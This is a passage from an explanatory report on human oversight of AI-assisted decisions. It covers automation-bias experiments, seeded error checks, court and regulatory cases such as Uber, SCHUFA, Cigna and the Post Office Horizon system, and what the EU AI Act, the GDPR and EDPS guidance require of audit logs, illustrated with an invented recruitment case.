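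Gaudeul and colleagues also interviewed 13 participants for an hour each. The interviewees generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. One banker said that "a bank is there to make money, not to help people". They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Interviews with 13 volunteers cannot show how common these attitudes are, but they point to a gap in the fuller version of R-2208, which records that the recruiter was allowed to invite the applicant but not whether her employer had told her when she should do so.

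### Doctors who received wrong advice

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation. The best-known medical demonstration is a 2023 mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, even very experienced radiologists' accuracy in that study fell from 82.3% to 45.5% when the supposed AI's suggestion was wrong.

Newer trials test whether training helps. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. The researchers gave half of the physicians unaltered suggestions and the other half suggestions with errors planted in three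 of the six cases.

Blinded reviewers scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning. Scores averaged 84.9% in the group given unaltered suggestions and 73.3% in the group given some suggestions with planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If both groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the raw gap of 11.6 points across all six cases implies a gap of about 23 points on the other three. About 70% of the physicians chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a medical journal's summary service.

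The logistics company's proof that recruiter 07 attended a course would therefore be weak evidence that she can resist a wrong recommendation, though it would still matter under Article 26(2).

The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice is worse than none. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) includes that comparison. Clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time on their own and 50% with an inaccurate AI. Having the system withhold its more doubtful advice raised the latter figure to 55%, but also led clinicians to miss more patients who had the condition.

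*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, found a smaller effect. Automation bias "in its purest form" occurred in only about 7% of cases, and the AI generally improved the participants' performance. Time pressure did not make the bias more frequent, but it may have made the resulting errors worse.

Screen design can also affect whether reviewers correct errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested data labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort. Asking recruiters for a reason only when they override the tool could have the same effect.

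*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up trial of a warning display with 72 AI-trained physicians. The display showed ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark, along with a score and a traffic light for each suggestion, based on ratings from three other language models. Physicians who saw the display scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial cannot show which part of the display helped. If a similar display were used in recruitment, the rating models might share the ranking tool's biases, in which case a green light would make a bad recommendation more convincing.

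### A diagram of what the agent did

In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied the record that people used to check an AI agent's work, whereas the experiments above varied the advice or the warnings that came with it. Their 20 participants used AI agents at least weekly. In each session, a participant watched a replay of an agent doing an office task and then judged whether the agent had succeeded. In the chat-only condition, participants had the original prompt, a progress list and the result. In the workflow condition, they could also open a diagram of the agent's steps and inspect each step's inputs and outputs.

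Participants judged the task correctly in 15 of 23 sessions with the workflow and 7 of 23 without it. The researchers also coded the screen recordings to see what people had checked. The table gives the number of correct judgements for each pattern:

| What the participant checked | Chat only | With workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing visible | 0 of 3 | – |
| The output only | 1 of 10 | – |
| The workflow only | – | 0 of 2 |
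| The output and the workflow, separately | – | 4 of 8 |
| Different sources against each other | 6 of 10 | 11 of 13 |

The form of the record changed what people checked. Participants looked only at the output, or at nothing, in 13 of 23 sessions without the workflow and in none with it. But comparing sources, the most successful approach, rose only from 10 sessions to 13. Participants chose how to review, so careful people may have been both more likely to compare sources and more likely to be right.

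A bigger problem is that every task in the study contained an error, so the right answer was always that the agent had failed. Participants would have scored well even if the diagram had only made them more suspicious in general. The experiment therefore cannot show how often the workflow leads people to reject good work.

In the recruitment task, the agent screened three CVs for a developer job in Europe and accepted a candidate whose stated location was fictional. Three of six participants judged this correctly with the workflow and two of six without it, the smallest improvement of any task. One participant saw three CVs and three rows in the results and assumed nothing was wrong. The workflow helped far more when the agent had sent two groups of articles to the wrong places (five of six were correct with it and one of six without it), because that mistake was visible in the diagram. Similarly,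 a rebuilt chain for APP-7315 would probably help a reader notice a letter with no approval behind it, but not that the tool had misread a certificate.

The format of an AI's explanation can also affect how well people judge its advice. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* tested different explanation formats on 101 radiologists. Step-by-step reasoning improved their diagnoses most, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong advice.

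None of these participants had to answer a legal question from a log months after the event. Janssen's planned comparison of record formats would come closer to that situation.

### Twelve choices and a few euros

The professionals in the hiring and lending experiment made 12 choices and earned about five euros on average. The physicians in Pakistan diagnosed invented patients for 75 minutes, and Wu and colleagues paid their participants with a €15 gift card. None of these experiments reproduced the workload of reviewing 200 applications in a week, and no applicant lost a job because of a participant's mistake.

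The participants also knew they were being studied, which may have made them more careful than usual. Low stakes could make participants less careful. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that much of the evidence for automation bias came from online crowd workers with little reason to make an effort. Studies of experts doing their real tasks found much weaker automation bias or none.

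An hour-long laboratory experiment also cannot capture a slow change like the rise in approvals among GitHub reviewers over seven months. Errors were far more common in these experiments than they should be at work. A recruiter whose tool is wrong once in a hundred cases has much less reason to stay alert than a physician who gets bad advice in three cases out of six. A company that wants to know how well its recruiters catch errors will have to measure their performance on the job.

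### Seeded checks

A seeded check places a known error among real cases and logs whether the reviewer catches it. Airports already test baggage screeners this way. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes software that adds stored images of bombs, guns and knives to the X-rays of passengers' bags. Many countries require the software, partly because real threats are so rare, and airports also use the results to find screeners who miss too many of the images.

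The logistics company could create fictional applicants who hold the required certificate and have the tool recommend rejecting them for lacking it. A recruiter who opens the application can see the mistake, and nobody can dispute the right answer. The European Data Protection Supervisor also advises injecting anomalies.

The company should keep the list of seeded cases and their correct answers away from the recruiters. Before the test, it can add a random value to the list, hash the result and send the hash to the works council. This prevents the company from later dropping the cases its recruiters missed and reporting only the rest. It should also number its tests so that it cannot run five and publish only the best.

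Suppose the company seeds 20 errors into recruiter 07's queue over three months and she catches 14. Her catch rate is 70%, but 20 cases leave a lot to chance. A common formula for the 95% confidence interval, the Wilson interval, is:

`(p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n)`

With p = 0.7, n = 20 and z = 1.96, the interval is 48% to 85%. She may be missing anywhere from half of such errors to one in seven, and a colleague who caught 17 may be no better than she is. If she had caught 140 out of 200, the interval would be 63% to 76%, but reviewing 200 fictional applications would take her a long time. Pooling the results of ten recruiters would give the company a better estimate for the team, but not for any individual recruiter.

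The catch rate is also an incomplete measure, because a recruiter who overrode every recommendation would catch all 20 errors. The company also needs cases where it knows the tool is right. Suppose recruiter 07 wrongly overrides 10% of those. If 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, she will correct 70 of them but wrongly override 90 of the 900 correct ones. That leaves 120 wrong decisions, more than the 100 the tool would have made alone.

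Discrimination is harder to plant as a test error. A recommendation to reject a woman ranked 188th looks like any other, and the unfairness becomes visible only when a man with the same qualifications gets an interview. The company could plant pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's gender, but a recruiter who sees them three days apart can't spot an error in either one. The company would have to compare the final decisions across many pairs.

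Seeded checks also raise ethical problems. If the company altered a real applicant's recommendation and the recruiter missed it, the applicant could lose an interview, so fictional or closed cases are safer. The company also has to keep these test cases out of its hiring statistics. Recruiters should know that tests take place, but not which cases are tests. Knowing this may make them more careful with every applicant, which is good for applicants but means that the catch rate describes recruiters who know they are being tested. It would also be unfair to discipline recruiter 07 for scoring 70% when the interval runs from 48% to 85%.

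Reviewers may also learn to recognise the tests. Riz à Porta and colleagues note that some projected threats look unrealistic because of visual flaws. Recruiters might spot fictional applicants by their similar wording or an unusual email address, and will warn each other. If the log shows that recruiter 07 spends four minutes on each seeded case and 12 seconds on everything else, she has probably worked out which is which. The company can also ask recruiters afterwards to guess which cases were fictional. If they do much better than chance, the company should not apply their catch rate to real applicants.

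## How courts and investigators have used records of human review

Even if the logistics company never tested recruiter 07 with seeded cases, it may have to defend her work in court. No court has ruled on human oversight under the AI Act, because the high-risk duties don't apply yet. But judges, regulators and journalists have examined similar claims of human review under other laws.

In the EU, these disputes usually depend on Article 22 of the GDPR. With some exceptions, it prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company accused of breaching it can defend itself by persuading the court that a human was really involved in the decision.

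### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

Uber permanently closed the accounts of four drivers whom it accused of fraud. *Uber judgment*, a summary of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati, reports Uber's defence that software with dozens of rules flagged possible fraud and two members of its risk team then made the final decision. Uber said its internal protocols required them to consider facts beyond the software's output. According to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, the two employees had to agree.

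In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted this account. The blog EU Law Analysis (2021) explains that the drivers had not contested Uber's description of the review, and Dutch civil courts treat uncontested statements as proven. Uber's records therefore had little to do with the court's decision.

They did contest it on appeal. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that Uber had decided three of the four cases solely by automated means. Biber (2024), in *Between Humans and Machines*, quotes its finding that the human intervention was not "much more than a purely symbolic act". The court did not need to find that the two employees were invented. Uber lost because it had not shown what they contributed:

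| What Uber did not show | Record that could have helped |
|---|---|
| How the employees influenced the decision | Notes of what each of them checked, and cases in which they rejected the software's suspicion |
| Their qualifications and level of knowledge | Training and job records from the time of the decision |
| That anyone had contacted the three drivers or heard their side | Messages, or a note of a call |
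| Examples or numbers of blocked drivers whose cases the team decided after talking to them | Counts of such cases, with their outcomes |

The second item comes from the judgment as quoted in *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU over Uber* (2023), a press release from Worker Info Exchange, which brought the case. The last item comes from WageIndicator's *April 2023*.

An approval log with two account numbers and two timestamps for each driver would not have filled any of these gaps. It would have supported Uber's claim that two people acted, but the court wanted to know whether they were able to judge the case and whether their judgement made any difference.

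Uber's other documents also weakened its case. According to Biber, the court noted that the company's privacy statement described the deactivation of fraudulent users as automated decision-making, and that its messages to drivers were too general to mention any particular conduct. If the logistics company's privacy notice says that software decides who gets an interview, a lawyer will cite that sentence against the company alongside R-2208.

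The court reached the opposite conclusion about the fourth driver (number 3 in the judgment). Uber said its staff had interviewed him before closing his account, and nobody disputed this. BDK Advokati reports that the interview made actual human intervention sufficiently plausible. An interview is unusually good evidence because the person affected was there and can confirm or deny that it happened. The applicant in the invented case has no first-hand knowledge of what recruiter 07 did on 20 March.

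Uber disputed the finding in a statement reported by the trade publication TaxiPoint, saying that humans had reviewed the decisions and that the rulings concerned only a few drivers in very specific circumstances.

In a later and much larger case, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 on 17 August 2026, after complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022. The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in temporary blocks on drivers suspected of fraud and in temporary or permanent blocks on drivers with low customer ratings, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French authority, CNIL. Uber told Reuters that its policies include human reviews, as Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Uber has appealed, and the European Data Protection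 Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* notes that no court has given a final decision.

The fraud part of the fine concerns the temporary block, which comes before any permanent deactivation. A driver blocked for a week loses that week's income even if someone later reviews the case carefully. A log that covers only the final approval can therefore omit the decision that matters legally. For example, if the ranking tool hid low-scoring applicants from recruiters until the vacancy closed, that step would still be automated even if a confirmation was recorded afterwards.

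### What Uber and Ola had to explain

The Court of Appeal decided two related cases on the same day. In one, drivers wanted information about how Uber set fares and allocated rides. In the other, three drivers asked Uber's competitor Ola about its "fraud probability score" and the earnings profiles it kept on them, among other things. The Ola dispute was mainly about access to information, so it is less useful than the Uber deactivation case for understanding how to prove human review.

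According to WageIndicator's summary, the Ola ruling requires information complete enough for a driver to understand the reasons for a decision or challenge it. The Dutch case note *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) adds that in the deactivation case the court required disclosure of the factors behind the decision and their weight at an aggregate level. Both companies argued that this would reveal trade secrets. The court held that withholding everything was neither necessary nor proportionate, since they could have disclosed some of the information.

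In October 2023 the District Court found that Uber had not given two drivers the information required by the deactivation ruling. *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, an announcement by the drivers' union ADCU, reports that the penalty would grow by €4,000 for each day of delay.

Metikoš criticises the 2023 rulings for limiting this right to an explanation to decisions that fall under Article 22. The driver whom Uber had interviewed therefore lost on both points, as his case was not solely automated and Uber did not owe him an explanation of the software's logic. A company that proves human involvement avoids both the ban and this duty to explain, so it has good reason to make a thin review look substantial. Article 86 of the AI Act partly closes this gap for Annex III systems such as recruitment tools, because its right to an explanation also covers decisions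 that are not solely automated.

### When the score is already the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks and other businesses. A woman known in the case as OQ had been refused a loan and wanted to know how SCHUFA had scored her. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but withheld the rest as a trade secret. It argued that the bank had made the decision, so Article 22 of the GDPR did not apply to the score.

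The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that division of labour in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). According to the law firm Michalsons, the court ruled that the score is itself an automated individual decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The court returned the case to a German court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a national exemption allowed the scoring.

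Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's important observation that a low score led "in almost all cases" to a refusal by the bank. Biber reports that the Wiesbaden court based its view of the score's decisive role on the experience of data protection authorities. A bank with a good override log could have tested that claim against its own decisions.

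The log would have to separate low scores from high ones. Suppose the ranking tool recommends rejecting 190 of the 240 applicants and interviewing the other 50, and the recruiters do this:

| Tool's recommendation | Applications | Recruiters agreed | Recruiters overrode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject | 190 | 190 | 0 |
| Interview | 50 | 26 | 24 |

Nobody with a low score got an interview, so the tool's recommendation led to a rejection every time. A company that reported only the overall override rate of 10%, which looks like fairly active supervision, would be hiding the figure most relevant to SCHUFA.

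Even a 100% agreement rate would not fully prove that the recruiters relied on the tool, because a missing certificate may have led both to the same result. A second review by recruiters who had not seen the scores would help. If they rejected 185 of the same 190 applicants, the company could plausibly argue that the tool had changed very little. If they rejected only 120, the tool's recommendation probably influenced many of the other 70 decisions. The court set no percentage at which reliance becomes strong, and a company that waits for one before keeping these figures will have none to present in the meantime.

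The ruling applies easily to recruitment. DataGuidance's *Hamburg* reports that, on the day of the judgment, Hamburg's data protection commissioner compared AI systems that prepare decisions with credit agencies. However, SCHUFA calculated scores for its own business, while a recruitment vendor usually processes applicants' data on behalf of the employer, who would then normally be responsible for the automated decision. A vendor that built its own database of candidates and sold the same scores to many employers would be much more like SCHUFA, and would need the employers' override records to defend itself.

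### What Dun & Bradstreet had to explain

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit standing insufficient. An Austrian court ruled, in a final decision, that the agency had failed to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The dispute over what the agency then had to provide reached the CJEU as *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025).

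The court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, a phrase that datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* quotes. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. A complicated formula would not be enough, but the court suggested that telling the person how different data about her would have changed the result might be.

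For APP-7315, the company might say that the applicant scored 41 and would have scored 58 (an invented figure) with the required certificate. To calculate the second score correctly in October, the vendor would need version 3.2 of the tool and the data that went into it on 20 March. M-90312 contains the version number, but if the vendor has since replaced the model and kept no copy, it can only explain how a newer version would score the application, not the procedure actually applied.

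A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides (law firm Arthur Cox, *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, 2025). Confidentiality may therefore prevent the applicant from seeing part of a log, but it is a poor reason not to keep a log.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

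The best-known figures on hurried human review come from a March 2023 report by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum on PxDx, a system that the American health insurer Cigna used to check claims. PxDx checked whether the tests and procedures in a claim were ones that Cigna considered appropriate for the patient's diagnosis. If they were not, the claim went to a company doctor, who could sign off on denials in batches.

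Internal records seen by reporters showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that it took ten seconds to submit 50 denials, and that the doctors did not open the patients' files.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that the system checked whether doctors had submitted the right codes for common, low-cost procedures, and that this helped to speed up payments. It also stressed that the review happened after treatment and so did not deny anyone care. (A patient could still receive the bill.)

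Short review times are ambiguous, as the 12 seconds in APP-7315 show, but an average of 1.2 seconds over hundreds of thousands of cases is much harder to explain innocently, because nobody can open and read a medical file in that time. Cigna's best answer is that a mismatch between two codes needs no medical judgement, which may well be true for some claims. If so, individual review of those claims was unnecessary, but Cigna's insurance plans still promised a doctor's decision.

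Patients made that argument in *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, a proposed class action filed in a federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some claims and let others continue. He reasoned that the plans gave decisions on medical necessity to a medical director, and that Cigna could not reasonably read them as allowing an algorithm to decide. He did not decide at this stage what the doctors had actually done. Their sign-offs, which Cigna might have used to prove medical review, are now some of the main evidence against it.

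### Horizon and who could write to the log

The British Post Office scandal involved financial records and no AI. Subpostmasters, who ran local branches as independent businesses, entered their transactions in Horizon, a computer system supplied by Fujitsu. If Horizon showed more cash than the branch held, the Post Office demanded that the subpostmaster pay the difference, and often prosecuted for theft or false accounting. More than 900 people were convicted in cases that relied on Horizon data.

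In *Bates v Post Office*, about 550 claimants argued in the High Court of England and Wales that faults in Horizon had caused many of the shortfalls. The Post Office replied that the system was robust. It had for years denied that anyone outside a branch could alter its records.

In December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser found that the original version of the system was not remotely robust, and that bugs had caused discrepancies in branch accounts. He also found that Fujitsu's staff could insert, edit or delete transaction data remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge. In the original version, an entry inserted through the branch's counter could look as if the subpostmaster had made it.

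For several years, Fujitsu's logs of this access recorded only that staff with special privileges had logged on or off, not what they had done in between. Much of the claimants' best evidence came from Fujitsu's internal error reports, which the Post Office had at first resisted disclosing.

Horizon's records could attribute a transaction to the wrong person even when nobody at Fujitsu had interfered. In 2013 a Post Office employee examined a disputed reversal at a branch in Lepton, Yorkshire. Horizon had generated it automatically while recovering from a lost connection, but the standard data showed it under the subpostmaster's account. The employee warned that courts might misinterpret such data in prosecutions.

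Hash chains would not have solved this problem, because such entries carried the wrong name from the start. Anyone reading R-2208 should therefore ask which people and programs could write to the R partition on 20 March, and under whose name. The vendor's support staff need their own accounts, and someone other than the vendor should hold the record of each support session.

English law also made it harder for the subpostmasters to defend themselves. Until 2000, prosecutors who relied on computer records had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament abolished that requirement, and courts returned to a common-law presumption that a machine works correctly unless there is evidence that it does not. A defendant with no access to Fujitsu's error reports could hardly produce such evidence. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on reforming the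 presumption in criminal cases. The ministry had to consider how to exclude everyday material such as text messages, since a duty to prove the reliability of every phone would slow trials for little benefit.

### Court-ordered disclosure under the Product Liability Directive

The EU's new product liability directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, deals with the same imbalance in claims for compensation. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The injured person must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier in two ways that concern logs.

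Under Article 9, claimants who present enough facts and evidence to make their claim plausible can ask the court to order disclosure. The defendant must then hand over relevant evidence at its disposal, limited to what is necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. Under Article 10, if the defendant fails to comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. The defendant can try to rebut the presumption.

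The court must also presume a defect if the product breached mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. The directive's preamble gives the example of a product that lacks legally required logging. A vendor whose high-risk system could not record what Article 12 of the AI Act requires might therefore start a trial with the court presuming a defect.

Suppose a hospital's triage tool ranks a patient too low and she suffers permanent injury while waiting. She can sue the vendor as the manufacturer, and the court can order it to disclose the logs it holds. If the vendor refuses, she no longer has to prove the defect herself. The outcome is less clear if the vendor lawfully deleted the logs before she complained, because the disclosure duty covers evidence "at its disposal". The hospital is usually not a defendant under this directive, so she may have to obtain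 the log of what its nurses saw and did through other national procedures.

The directive gives the rejected applicant almost nothing, because it does not cover the lost chance of a job. It covers death and personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that is not used exclusively for work, and the loss or corruption of data that are not used for professional purposes. According to its preamble, discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial loss do not by themselves create liability. In 2023 Metikoš pointed to a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which contained rules on evidence for harm caused by high-risk AI, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025.

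Equal treatment law offers the applicant more. In *Meister v Speech Design* (2012), the CJEU held that a rejected applicant has no automatic right to learn whom the employer hired, but that an employer's refusal to disclose any information can count towards a presumption of discrimination. If the applicant has other signs of unequal treatment, the logistics company would be unwise to ignore a request about APP-7315.

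### How far these cases guide the AI Act

The law firm DLA Piper argues in *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) that data protection law and the AI Act are converging on the same practical expectations. The argument is convincing on the reviewer's competence and authority. BDK Advokati concludes from the Uber case that the reviewer must be authorised and competent to change the decision, and Article 26(2) of the AI Act also requires competence and authority. An authority examining recruiter 07's work could reasonably ask for the same evidence that Uber failed to provide.

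But a company can comply with one of the two laws and breach the other. Article 22 of the GDPR concerns the individual decision, while the AI Act requires the vendor to make oversight possible and the company to assign suitable people to it. If a senior manager had interviewed the applicant before the rejection, the decision would probably not have been solely automated. The company could still breach Article 26(2) if the recruiters who normally supervise the tool had no training. A system could also meet Article 14 without a person approving each decision, and still make decisions that the GDPR prohibits.

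The CJEU rulings will probably matter most, because the same court will interpret the AI Act. If it looked beyond a recruiter's signature in a GDPR case, it would probably not accept the same signature without question under the AI Act. The Amsterdam rulings do not bind courts in other countries, and the Dutch authority's fine is still under appeal. *Bates* and the Cigna litigation have no authority in the EU. Their facts are relevant mainly because both organisations had plenty of records, and those records misled people about who had done what.

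The burden of proof may also differ. The GDPR requires a company to be able to demonstrate that it complies, which helps explain why gaps in Uber's account counted against Uber. The AI Act requires vendors to demonstrate on request that their systems conform, but requires deployers only to cooperate with the authorities. An authority that accuses the logistics company of giving recruiter 07 too little training or time may therefore have to prove more of its case, and a log with little detail would make that harder.

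## What authorities and standards bodies ask for

An authority investigating recruiter 07's work would first have to get the records from the vendor and the logistics company. The AI Act gives it several ways to do so but does not list any records that would prove effective oversight. Advice from data protection authorities, draft technical standards and the practice of inspectors in older fields provide some of the missing guidance.

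### Powers to demand logs

Under Article 21, an authority can send the vendor a reasoned request for information showing that its system meets the Act's requirements. The article, reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Cooperation with competent authorities*, also obliges the vendor to give access to the automatically generated logs it controls. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Cooperation with Competent Authorities*, the duty starts with the other high-risk duties, on 2 December 2027 for recruitment tools. After the applicant's complaint, an authority could use Article 21 to ask for M-90311 and M-90312.

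Article 21 binds only vendors, but the logistics company holds the recruiter's confirmation. Article 74 covers the company too, because it applies the EU's general market surveillance regulation, (EU) 2019/1020, to everyone under the Act, including deployers. That regulation lets authorities demand documents and data about compliance, enter business premises and inspect without notice. The company's own HR system wrote R-2208, so the entry may fall outside the AI Act's retention rule, but the authority could probably still demand it if the company had not already deleted it.

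Article 74 also gives authorities full access to the vendor's documentation and the data it used to train and test the system. They can see the source code only if they need it to assess conformity and other checks have proved insufficient. An authority investigating why the tool gave APP-7315 a score of 41 would normally have to test version 3.2 before it could ask for the code.

Equal treatment bodies get their documents through the market surveillance authority. The amended Article 77, published on EUR-Lex, entitles them to information "created or maintained" under the Act, in a machine-readable format. R-2208 may not qualify if no provision of the Act required the company to create it. If the documents are not enough, the body can ask the authority to organise technical tests of the system. A test could run pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's gender through the ranking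 tool, which would reveal more about discrimination than any single approval record.

Article 73 requires the vendor to report a serious incident to the authority without waiting to be asked. It must do so within 15 days of learning of the incident, or sooner in some cases, such as a death. Serious incidents include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so a tool that systematically ranked women lower could be reportable, while one mistaken rejection over a certificate probably would not be. A company that discovers a serious incident must tell the vendor immediately.

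The vendor must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Article 73 doesn't mention deleting logs, but an automatic deletion the following week could destroy the best evidence of what happened. Both companies need a way to suspend deletion as soon as somebody reports a problem.

### Who supervises recruitment, credit and biometrics

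Each member state chooses which authority oversees recruitment tools, because the Act doesn't assign them to a particular kind. Germany's government, for example, picked the Federal Network Agency, which also regulates telecoms and energy, as its main authority for the Act.

By default, the authority that already supervises a bank also oversees the AI that the bank uses in lending. A member state may choose another authority if it coordinates with the bank's supervisor. A credit agency that is not a regulated financial institution may come under a different authority from the bank that buys its scores.

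Member states must appoint a data protection authority, or a body that meets the same conditions of independence, to supervise biometric systems used for law enforcement, border management and justice. Each country's designated authority supervises other biometric systems. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) supervises AI systems that EU institutions use.

The 2026 amendments moved responsibility for some systems from national authorities to the AI Office, a department of the European Commission. The Office is now solely responsible for many systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine. Exceptions include critical infrastructure and some systems provided by financial institutions.

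If the ranking tool's vendor had also developed the language model inside it, the AI Office would supervise the vendor, but a national authority would still supervise the logistics company, which only uses the tool. The two authorities must cooperate, but the investigation would divide roughly where the log does, between the M partition and the R partition.

The AI Office can order a company under its supervision to keep all data and documents needed to assess compliance. Such an order would stop the company from routinely deleting logs once they are six months old. Without one, the logs may be deleted long before the AI Office loses its power to impose fines, which it keeps for up to five years after an infringement ends. AI Office officials can also copy records, question staff during an inspection and seal the premises.

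### The maximum fines

Article 99 sets the maximum fine for breaching a vendor's or deployer's main duties at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. These duties include keeping logs and assigning competent people to oversight. Giving an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request carries a maximum fine of €7.5 million or 1% of turnover.

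Small and medium-sized companies face the lower of the two amounts in each case. The 2026 amendments extended this concession to "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750 employees and meet limits on turnover or assets. If the logistics company has 400 employees and a turnover of €80 million, its maximum fine for breaching Article 26 is €2.4 million, down from €15 million before the amendments.

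If the same company gave the authority a file in which somebody had changed 10:14:07 to 10:04:07, the maximum fine for the misleading information would be €800,000, a third of the maximum for failing to keep the log at all. Doctoring the log would still be a large risk, because the authority can count lack of cooperation against the company when setting other fines, and forging evidence may be a crime under national law.

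Penalties for late incident reports are less consistent. Article 73 is not on the list of duties with the 3% maximum, so national law sets the penalty when a national authority handles the case. But the AI Office can apply the 3% maximum to any breach by the companies it supervises.

### What the EDPS recommends

The EDPS has published some of the most detailed official advice on checking human oversight. Its report *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (September 2025) describes common mistaken assumptions about human reviewers and suggests remedies. One remedy is for organisations to presume that a system is making the decisions when people rely heavily on its recommendations, and to design their oversight accordingly.

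The report adopts four conditions for effective oversight from research by Sterz and colleagues. The reviewer needs a way to intervene, access to the relevant information, real freedom to override the system, and intentions that fit the role. The fuller version of R-2208 covers the first two fairly well, since it records the available buttons and the displayed material. On the third, its delegation shows that recruiters have formal authority to override the system, but not whether a manager reprimands those who use it. No approval record would show whether the reviewer's intentions fit the role.

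Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme issued debt notices to welfare recipients by matching income data automatically. The EDPS reports that many employees processed notices without proper review, partly because internal targets rewarded volume. A log of their approvals would show who processed each notice, but an investigator would also need to see the targets to understand why employees didn't review the notices properly.

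The EDPS recommends regular external audits that examine people as well as software. It cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendation in 95% of cases. The EDPS sees that figure as a reason to ask whether the officers exercised independent judgement, but accepts that it may also reflect justified trust.

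The EDPS suggests that auditors consider whether reviewers should record their own view before they see the system's. This could make their agreement with the system more informative. At the logistics company, recruiter 07 would open the application without the score, enter "reject" or "interview", and only then see the tool's recommendation. The log would need separate entries for her first view, the display of the score and her final decision. If her first view was "reject", the tool could not have caused it unless she had seen the score elsewhere. If she changed "interview" to "reject" after seeing the score, the log would capture the tool's influence on that case.

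The order of those entries is then important evidence, so the HR system should write them all to the same partition. The same applies when two people review a decision. The EDPS distinguishes between a second reviewer who checks the first decision and two reviewers who decide without knowing each other's answer. Two approvals look the same in the log in both cases unless each entry also records whether the reviewer could see the other approval.

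### The May 2026 checklist

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* turns this advice into a list of items to check. It is a self-assessment aid for EU institutions, and the EDPS states that it is not a formal test of compliance. It also doesn't determine when the law requires human oversight. The logistics company has no duty to follow it, although a national authority could reasonably use its questions.

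These are the items most relevant to an audit log:

| EDPS recommendation | What the logistics company could keep |
|---|---|
| Record and analyse all overrides | Every override, with notes on patterns and any action taken |
| Audit a sample of logs at a defined rate, for example 10% | The selection method, the cases selected and the findings |
| Include different kinds of outcome in the sample | Separate samples of rejections and interview invitations |
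| Document how often operators agree and disagree with each other | Paired decisions by recruiters on the same applications |
| Inject anomalies and measure the accuracy and speed of responses | Results of seeded checks |
| Set a maximum workload for each shift | The limit, and the number of cases each recruiter handled |
| Reassess the oversight procedure when the system changes | A dated review for each new version of the tool |

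The fourth recommendation concerns how often people disagree with each other, not how often they override the tool. If two recruiters independently assess the same 50 applications and disagree on ten, their disagreement rate is 20%, whatever the tool recommended. This rate is useful when decisions have no clear right answer. If recruiters often disagree with each other but never with the tool, they may be deferring to it.

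A 10% sample can easily miss rare problems. If three of the 240 applications contain a discriminatory recommendation, a random sample of 24 has only about a 27% chance of including any of them. The 2025 report recommends raising the sampling rate for high-risk or uncertain cases and choosing samples that can reveal different effects on different groups. It also notes that sampling normally happens after the decision, so it may come too late for the person affected.

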